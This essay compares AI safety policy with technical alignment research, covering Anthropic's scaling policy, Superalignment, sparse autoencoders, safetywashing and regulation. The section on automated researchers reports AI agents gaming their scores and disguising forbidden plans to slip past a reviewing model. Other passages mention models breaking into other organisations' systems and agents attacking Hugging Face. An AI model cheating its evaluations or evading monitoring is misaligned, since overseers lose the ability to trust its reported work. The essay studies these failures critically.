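Anthropic tried to use its Responsible Scaling Policy to commit itself to safeguards before competition made them harder to adopt. It published the first version in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. The policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards ready when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, or to pause training or release until it did.

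On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer that stops alone loses ground to careless ones, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls a collective action problem. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't happened yet.

Anthropic had other reasons for weakening its voluntary commitment. The tests for dangerous capabilities were ambiguous. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but it was still unclear after a long laboratory trial how much they would help an attacker. Some of the security planned for later models under the old policy might be impossible without government help. The lack of binding rules also contributed. Anthropic complained that federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that government action on safety had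 been slow.

The new policy keeps the existing safeguards, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. For the most capable future models, whether Anthropic promises to delay depends on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All its close competitors can make such an argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
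| A competitor has a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race with careless competitors | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation that people who fear a race worry about most. Version 3.1, a later revision, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic), as every company already is.

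Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI were initially negative about the change. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argued that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The new policy adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but the company still sets those goals and judges its own progress.

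Williams and Freund warmed to the change after studying it, because the old pledge had been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and thought it better for it to admit this than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. The old pledge had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger a pause.

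That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it makes voluntary promises look worse. A pledge that a company drops when competition makes it hard to keep gives little protection in a race, even if the company is open about dropping it.

Making promises enforceable doesn't solve this by itself. California's SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, so Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses one of Nathan Calvin's criticisms, that this framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If the criticism is right, the law encouraged Anthropic to keep its more ambitious commitments in a document that the state can't enforce.

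### Delays without a pledge

Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas incidents had prompted OpenAI's pauses that summer.

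*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The blog Tech Trenches replied that outsiders can't verify the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. Tech Trenches still believed there had been some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

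Anthropic made this decision around the time of its stock market listing on 19 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported that the company now faces shareholder pressure for profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests with the public's, but no company of its size has tested how well that works. The delay shows that a leading developer may give up time for safety without being forced to, but not what Anthropic would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

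Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition limits voluntary restraint, since Anthropic would accept the longer wait if its rivals had to wait as well.

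### Which methods need a mandate

Companies don't need a mandate to adopt a safety method that improves their product or mainly protects the developer, as OpenAI's expensive monitoring of its own agents does. A high alignment tax isn't an obstacle if the company that bears it also gets most of the benefit.

Cheap methods that protect outsiders are a harder case. A conscientious company may adopt them, and research that lowers their cost will persuade others. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without a classifier. If five developers have capable models and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of installing good classifiers, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. A mandate is useful for getting the last one or two developers to install classifiers and for stopping the others from removing theirs later. It would also have to address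 openly released models, perhaps by requiring developers to add safeguards before release that users can't simply switch off.

Safety methods that drive customers to competitors need a rule that covers those competitors too. Text watermarks are one example, and any safeguard that makes a model noticeably less obedient than its rivals might be another.

The case for a mandate is strongest for methods that delay a release, such as holding back a powerful model until its developer can show that it is safe. How much a company loses by waiting depends on how close its rivals are, including those abroad, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has really waited. A donor who expects no binding rules should therefore prefer research that improves products, protects developers or makes safeguards very cheap. If the safety of advanced AI turns out to depend on waiting, companies may not wait even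 if a technical breakthrough lets them know when they should.

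## Two technical research programmes measured against their aims

Companies can adopt only the safety methods that researchers have finished. People who favour technical work expect researchers to finish enough of them, partly because results build on one another and experiments quickly show whether an idea works. Two ambitious programmes offer a check on these expectations. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The same year, researchers at several organisations began using sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can understand.

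### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people's judgment, which won't be reliable for a system much smarter than they are. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and to run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on the rest of the alignment problem. To count as a success, the team would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

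Nobody could test the supervision of superhuman AI in 2023, because there was none to supervise. For Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small language model took the place of the human supervisor, and a much stronger model took the place of the superhuman system:

1. They trained the small model on a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
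2. They trained the strong model on those flawed labels.
3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels.

They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one had recovered in spite of its poor teacher:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the strong model gets 80 per cent after training on correct labels, and the student gets 70 per cent. The student has recovered half the gap. If it had copied its supervisor's mistakes, it would have recovered none.

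On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Changing the training to reward GPT-4's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. But no method worked consistently on every kind of task. Results were especially poor for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a step in RLHF, and the researchers concluded that RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models without further research.

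The experiment was also easier than the real problem in two ways. GPT-4's training data already included a lot of text by people who were good at these tasks, so even a weak supervisor could draw out that knowledge. There may be no such text for tasks that are beyond people. A superhuman model's training data would also contain many human errors, which the model might learn to imitate, while GPT-4's training data contained few errors like those of a small model. Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in products.

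### The computing power that didn't arrive

OpenAI had promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team a little over ten months after announcing it. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team's work. All six said the team never received close to that share. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

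The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could have disputed almost any figure. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, that fifth would have been 2.5 per cent of the total three years later.

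As he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. One said the team had struggled to get chips from the start. The sources were anonymous and some may have been bitter, but their accounts largely agree, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

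OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation that would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their companies, and argued that safety work shouldn't happen in a silo. Critics replied that a dedicated team is better at getting resources. But OpenAI's dedicated team didn't get them, at least after Sutskever lost his influence.

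The Superalignment team's dissolution weakens the claim that technical work needs nobody's consent, because the company's executives had to approve every budget, even though no legislature did. It isn't evidence that the problem is too hard, since the team stopped before it had time to find out. In the model at the start, a company's goodwill affects only *v*, the chance that it adopts a finished method. But when research needs a frontier developer's chips and unreleased models, goodwill also affects *m*, the chance that a method exists.

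### How sparse autoencoders work

A language model represents each word or piece of a word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. These lists are hard to interpret because the model seems to store more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate these concepts.

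The autoencoder first turns the list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list, *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. In the basic version, training makes this total as small as possible:

(squared difference between *x* and the rebuilt *x*) + *λ* × (sum of the entries in *f*)

The first part penalises a poor copy. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once, and *λ* sets how heavily. For example, *x* might contain 4,000 numbers and *f* 100,000, of which only 50 are above zero for any given word. With so few in use, each entry may stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers call the entries features, and work out what each one means by looking at the passages that activate it most.

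In October 2023 Anthropic used the method on a tiny language model and split a layer of 512 artificial neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to name. By May 2024 it had extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model produced text claiming to be the bridge. Others responded to deception or insecure code, which raised hopes that developers could monitor a model's internal activity for signs of danger.

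A month later OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Sutskever and Leike were co-authors. The autoencoder lost a good deal of information. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Google DeepMind was working on the method too. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues corrected distortions caused by the penalty on the entries of *f*. The company's interpretability team named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals in a progress update from that period.

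### A simpler method did better

In 2025 the same team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, tested whether the autoencoders had practical uses. They tried to detect prompts from users who wanted something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak attached. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks and some harmless prompts that looked harmful.

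For comparison they used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. This is one of the simplest classifiers there is. The team expected a detector that relied on a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. The results were the opposite:

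| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts |
| A single autoencoder feature | Too weak even for the training examples |
| About 20 features | Good on familiar kinds of prompt, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Features from an autoencoder with extra training on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
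| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | Much worse on unfamiliar prompts than the same probe on the originals |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder discarded information the detector needed. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion, and found that simple methods could also match the autoencoders at tasks such as spotting faults in a dataset. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that study, they admitted that they had repeatedly believed promising results at first, but that the autoencoder's advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong alternative.

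Sam Marks, who studies interpretability at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind test showed. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that split a model's activity into readable features and missed nothing, might not produce a better detector. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the test was only one of his reasons. He said that other practical uses had also failed and that most of the successes were in contrived settings.

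Marks was probably right about the single test, but Nanda's wider evidence is harder to answer. The best remaining argument for the autoencoders is that they don't require examples of a particular danger. Researchers can train a linear probe to detect harmful requests because they have thousands of examples, but they have none of a kind of deception that they haven't yet seen.

### What interpretability research kept

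Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the original hope more directly. They created artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders found only 9 per cent of them. Real language models may differ from artificial data, but this is a poor result for a method meant to find such features.

Simpler tools did better. Anthropic's newer classifiers for weapons questions use a linear probe as a first stage that takes little compute, so a method that DeepMind used only for comparison in its test now checks real conversations. Researchers still use activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. DeepMind's team kept sparse autoencoders for generating hypotheses and finding faults in data, but turned to other projects, such as studying models that researchers have deliberately trained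 to deceive. It was also pessimistic about the most ambitious aim, a complete list of the concepts inside a model, and doubted whether a single true list exists.

### What carries over to the next model

Ideas and experimental designs have carried over well. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analysed mathematically what limits the method Burns and colleagues tested. It showed that the student's performance depends heavily on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well calibrated the supervisor's confidence is. If trained for too long, the student can also start learning the supervisor's mistakes.

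Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) returned to the same problem with AI agents as the researchers. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent of the gap in five days for $18,000, while human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in seven. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a main author on the 2023 experiment, had joined Anthropic by then, and the research continued there after OpenAI dissolved its team.

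Trained tools become outdated much sooner. A sparse autoencoder fits the activations of one model, so the 34 million features learned from Claude 3 Sonnet are of little direct use for inspecting a Claude model from 2026. Even turning the same model into a chatbot changes its activations enough that extra training on chats improves the autoencoder. A linear probe also needs retraining, but this takes little compute. An inspection method that needs a lot of compute may therefore fall behind if developers release models faster than researchers can study them.

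Tests also go out of date. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool the best models of the time, may once have measured a distinct kind of robustness, but by 2024 models' scores on it closely followed their general ability.

The claim that technical results accumulate is therefore right about knowledge, including knowledge of what doesn't work, but mostly wrong about the tools built from it. A law needs less upkeep than an autoencoder because it stays in force until someone repeals or overrides it. But nobody can revoke a published finding the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

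### Quick scores and "safetywashing"

Burns and colleagues listed fast feedback among the advantages of their experiment, since it didn't require human supervisors. Sparse autoencoders offered fast feedback too, because researchers could measure how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations and then improve the design. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that better scores of this kind may not improve performance on practical tasks. DeepMind did not publish its disappointing test until about a year and a half after Anthropic's first results.

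Quick scores can mislead a whole field in the same way. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. For each of 26 chatbots, it combined results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between the models. It then checked whether models that ranked high on ability also ranked high on safety.

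Around half of the benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to general ability. In this selection of their results, 100 per cent would mean that the more able model always scored as safer, and a negative figure means that more able models tended to score as less safe:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
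| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Weapons proxy test, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

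For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A company can therefore improve its scores on the first three benchmarks by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They add that researchers have a reason to do something similar in grant applications, so a donor who wants to fund safety may fund capability instead.

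A more truthful model may be safer even if truthfulness correlates highly with general ability. But companies will probably improve truthfulness anyway as they build more capable models, so a donor's money should achieve more on problems such as sycophancy, which got worse with scale. The correlations are also calculated across different models. If a researcher changes the training of a single model and its safety score rises while its ability stays the same, general ability doesn't explain the improvement.

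### Feedback in research and in politics

An advocate can also see some results quickly. Anyone could read SB 53 and count the votes on the day Newsom signed it, but no one has measured how much the law reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The advocate and a researcher whose benchmark score rises have both met an intermediate aim but are guessing about the final one.

Researchers do have an advantage in checking those guesses. DeepMind could test an autoencoder and a linear probe on the same task, but nobody can observe California over the same year both with and without SB 53. Advocates can compare states, but states differ in many other ways and have too few serious incidents to compare. Researchers therefore get feedback faster and can correct their guesses more easily, which supports the third step of the argument.

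Feedback on technical safety work is weakest for the failures that matter most. In September 2026, after investigating how its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for this behaviour. Its researchers, much like legislators, learned about the danger from real incidents. Laws that require developers to report such incidents could improve feedback for both groups.

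### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The most encouraging recent evidence for technical work is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which describes a narrow version of the automated researcher that OpenAI wanted in 2023. Earlier in 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton used an AI agent in *A3* to reduce sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking, hallucination and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

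For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents could read each other's findings and build on them. They weren't allowed to use the benchmarks' own data or train the small model to imitate a stronger one, and a separate copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

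The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result on three to five benchmarks. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the third would have scored zero, compared with 60 per cent under an ordinary average. They rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

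According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced bad behaviour, in almost every case, in simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke it. The researchers tested each model before and after training, so the gains don't come just from using a more capable model.

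Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85 per cent with an average of 20 per cent for six researchers. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the agents' best method with an average human one. Anthropic says that the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The agents could also learn from roughly 150 attempts, while each human idea was tried once. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

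In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But Sonnet had worked to improve its score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used for the comparison, and the audit covered only ten failures, while Anthropic's normal training has to prevent many others.

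### What the automated researchers can't yet do

The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score through random variation. In other attempts, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from detected cheating. They caught the cheating largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which a future model might not do.

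The more serious limit is that the failures must be "well-characterized", in the title's words. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and there isn't one for a failure that nobody has noticed. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, so researchers couldn't test hundreds of fixes for them in half an hour each. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that commercial models usually go through.

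Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why success on easy-to-measure failures may not extend to the rest. Much of alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, such as whether a set of experiments is enough to call a model safe. Automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if none of them intends to deceive. Researchers who wrongly believe that they have succeeded will build the next model, which they could have delayed if they had known of the failure.

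Superalignment's original problem, how to supervise a system whose work people can't judge, is largely of this second kind. OpenAI's four-year deadline ends in July 2027, and no one has shown that they can supervise such a system. The August study also changes where donors should put extra money for technical work. If agents can search for fixes at $4 an hour, human researchers are probably more useful looking for failures that nobody has measured yet and building tests that a more capable model can't pass by accident or deceit.

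## What the cases show about speed, force and durability

Sceptics of AI policy expect rules to arrive too late, require too little, or disappear before they matter. The table lists the main attempts from the shortest lead time to the longest, followed by those that nobody can yet enforce. It leaves out measures aimed at state governments, such as the failed moratorium on state AI laws.

| Measure | Proposed | Enforceable | Lead time in months | What it compels | Penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 | What became of it |
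|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | June 2026 | Within days | Under 1 | An end to access to both models | Export penalties | Anthropic complied | Lifted after two weeks, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards |
| US chip controls on China | October 2022 | October 2022 | 0.5 | A licence to sell advanced AI chips | Fines and prison | Investigations and blacklistings | Tightened and loosened several times |
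| Biden's reporting order | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 | Reports on large models, their security and their tests | Criminal, for wilful refusal | No known prosecution | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US diffusion rule | January 2025 | Due in May 2025 | 4 | Licences for chips and unpublished model weights | Fines and prison | None | Dropped two days before the deadline |
| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | Security assessments and control of content | No approval, no public launch | Routine approval of chatbots | Softened before they took effect |
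| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | Safety frameworks that developers must follow, and incident reports | $1 million per violation | No penalty announced | Weakened before passage, now in force |
| OpenAI's restructuring terms | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 | Nonprofit control, and a committee that can halt releases | Court order | None known | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force | Weakened after passage |
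| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021, or June 2023 for these models | August 2026 | 63, or 37 | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Requests for information | Unchanged |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | Strict requirements for uses such as law enforcement | Fines | Not yet in force | Postponed by 16 months |
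| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Never | None | Safeguards, audits and no unreasonably dangerous releases | 10 to 30 per cent of a model's computing cost | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not passed | Unknown | Audits, licensed assessors and emergency suspensions | $1 million to $10 million a day | None | In committee |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | None | Nothing, though companies promised audits and controls | None | None | First deadlines at the end of December |
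| White House reporting mandate | October 2026 | No means of enforcement | None | Incident reports, in name | None | None known | In place |

Illinois's frontier law would come near New York's, since its audits don't begin until 2028, at least 17 months after the governor signed it.

So far none of these measures has been quick, forceful and lasting in its effect on frontier developers. The chip controls come closest, but they restrain the companies that sell chips. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are forceful and survived the Omnibus, but they took more than five years. SB 53 was quick and is still in force, but it requires little. It also hasn't yet proved durable, because by early December it had been in force for 11 months, slightly less than Biden's reporting duty lasted.

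SB 53 moved even faster than the table suggests. It began as a narrower bill, and Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the transparency duties only on 9 July 2025, less than six months before they took effect. But legislators could build on a year of debate over SB 1047 and an expert report that California had commissioned.

Governments have also used little of their power. Only one case clearly shows an American or European authority making a frontier developer strengthen a safeguard, and the authority did so through a two-week export control rather than a safety law.

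### How much each obstacle explains

Regulatory capture explains weak rules better than it explains missing ones. SB 1047 is the only case in the table where industry pressure may have decided the outcome, though Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. Industry pressure removed the most demanding parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but left the rest. Not every amendment favoured the companies. An earlier version of SB 53 counted a risk as catastrophic only above 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries.

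Capture can happen without corruption. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can work through people who move between government and industry. The later jobs of people who worked on the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues illustrate how small the pool of experts is: one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under the law, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them behaved improperly, but a state has to compete with the companies it regulates to hire people who understand both AI and the law.

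Companies' interests sometimes favour regulation. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic preferred federal rules but backed SB 53 because AI development wouldn't wait for Washington to reach a consensus. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

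Congress has passed little AI legislation because of gridlock. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, contained only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. States have passed many more. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12 per cent) became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Most had nothing to do with frontier safety, but they show that Congress's difficulties aren't typical of American legislatures. In November, Democrats took full control of six more state governments, which may make further state laws easier to pass.

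Gridlock has also protected state AI laws. In June, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding these laws would require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

Congress hasn't enacted preemption, so preemption hasn't decided any case in the table. The threat of federal action did help to kill Utah's bill. But because industry wants preemption, safety advocates can offer to support it in exchange for federal duties, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of such a trade. A safety group objected that the first draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, opposes broad preemption, but he told the panel Keith reported on that the federal government should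 handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. People on both sides could therefore accept a federal frontier law if it were strong enough.

Competition with China did not clearly decide any of these outcomes. Politicians have used it as an argument against rules, including rules too light to threaten the United States' lead, but it also led to some of the fastest and harshest controls in the table. China also imposed binding rules on its own developers. However, the table lists only proposals, so it omits any strict bills that legislators held back because they expected to lose the argument about China. The evidence on capture and gridlock has the same gap.

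Technical change has made several rules miss their targets, though it has not prevented any from taking effect. Nvidia redesigned its chips around the first export limits, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without triggering a report under SB 53's definition of an incident. A common reason, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), is that developers often use their most capable models internally before they release anything, while most regulation applies when a product reaches the public. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from its models while it trains and tests them. If so, a rule that applies only at release would regulate the safer version.

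New technology can also help legislators. ChatGPT gave the European Parliament a reason to add rules for general-purpose models, and the July attack prompted bills and lawsuits that would have been unlikely a year earlier. Some legislatures can update their rules more quickly than others. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend SB 53 quickly, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when its members agree.

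A change of administration did more damage than most of these five obstacles, though it isn't one of them. It ended Biden's reporting duty and the diffusion rule, the only two measures in the table that the government adopted and then cancelled outright. AI isn't unusual in this. Mehta notes that the American council that decides which financial firms need extra supervision tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026.

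### What the faster and more durable rules share

Every American measure that took less than six months used a power that Congress had granted earlier. Biden relied on a Korean War law, and the chip controls relied on one from 2018. State attorneys general also acted quickly because they already had the powers they needed. After the July attack, 15 states jointly demanded explanations from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

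Passing a new law may take too long to address a danger two years away, but a law that already gives officials a broad power can let them act within weeks when the danger appears. The export law of 2018, for example, was four years old when officials used it for the chip controls. An advocate with short timelines might care more about obtaining such a power than about writing detailed rules for today's models. She would still have to win the vote, and later officials might leave the power unused or use it badly.

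The more durable measures tend to be ones that no single party can cancel. A governor can't repeal SB 53 alone, and neither California nor OpenAI can end the restructuring agreement alone. Measures also last when the people who could cancel them have their own reasons to keep them. The chip controls outlasted Biden's presidency because Republicans also want to limit China, although Trump has changed the controls repeatedly. The government's AI testing institute survived partly because it was useful for national security.

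Companies' ability to comply also matters. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses when technical standards weren't ready, but developers of general-purpose models already had a Code to follow. However, the easiest rules to comply with are often those that require the least change. An advocate who wants a strict rule to last may first need to pay for the tests, standards and trained auditors that make it practical, and much of that work is technical.

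Statutes that let an expert agency update the details are the rules most likely to combine speed with durability. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends this for any federal law, so that an agency could change which models and incidents the law covers. The EU's Act partly works this way. The weakness of this approach is that an agency that can raise a standard quickly can usually lower it quickly too.

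### A comparison with invented numbers

The policy cases alone can't show whether technical work is a better investment than policy work. A worked example with invented numbers makes the comparison easier to see.

Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of finding a method that works, and developers have a 50% chance of adopting it. Technical work then has a 10% chance of succeeding (0.2 × 0.5). Suppose also that a rule has a 30% chance of passing, a 50% chance of surviving if it passes, and a 50% chance of being enforced if it survives. Policy then has a 7.5% chance of succeeding (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5).

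Technical work is ahead, but a modest drop in its chance of adoption would put it behind policy work. If the chance of adoption falls to 0.3, technical work has only a 0.06 chance of success overall. The two options are equal when the chance of adoption is 0.375. Human feedback would be far above that figure and OpenAI's text watermark far below it, so the better option depends on which safety method a donor has in mind.

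The chances that a rule passes, survives and is enforced also depend on how strict it is, so a campaign can raise its success rate by asking for less and still do less good. A weak rule might have a 0.8 chance of passing, a 0.8 chance of surviving and a 0.5 chance of being enforced, for a combined chance of 0.32. But if it achieves only a tenth as much as the strict rule, its expected benefit is 0.032 on the same scale, less than half the strict rule's 0.075.

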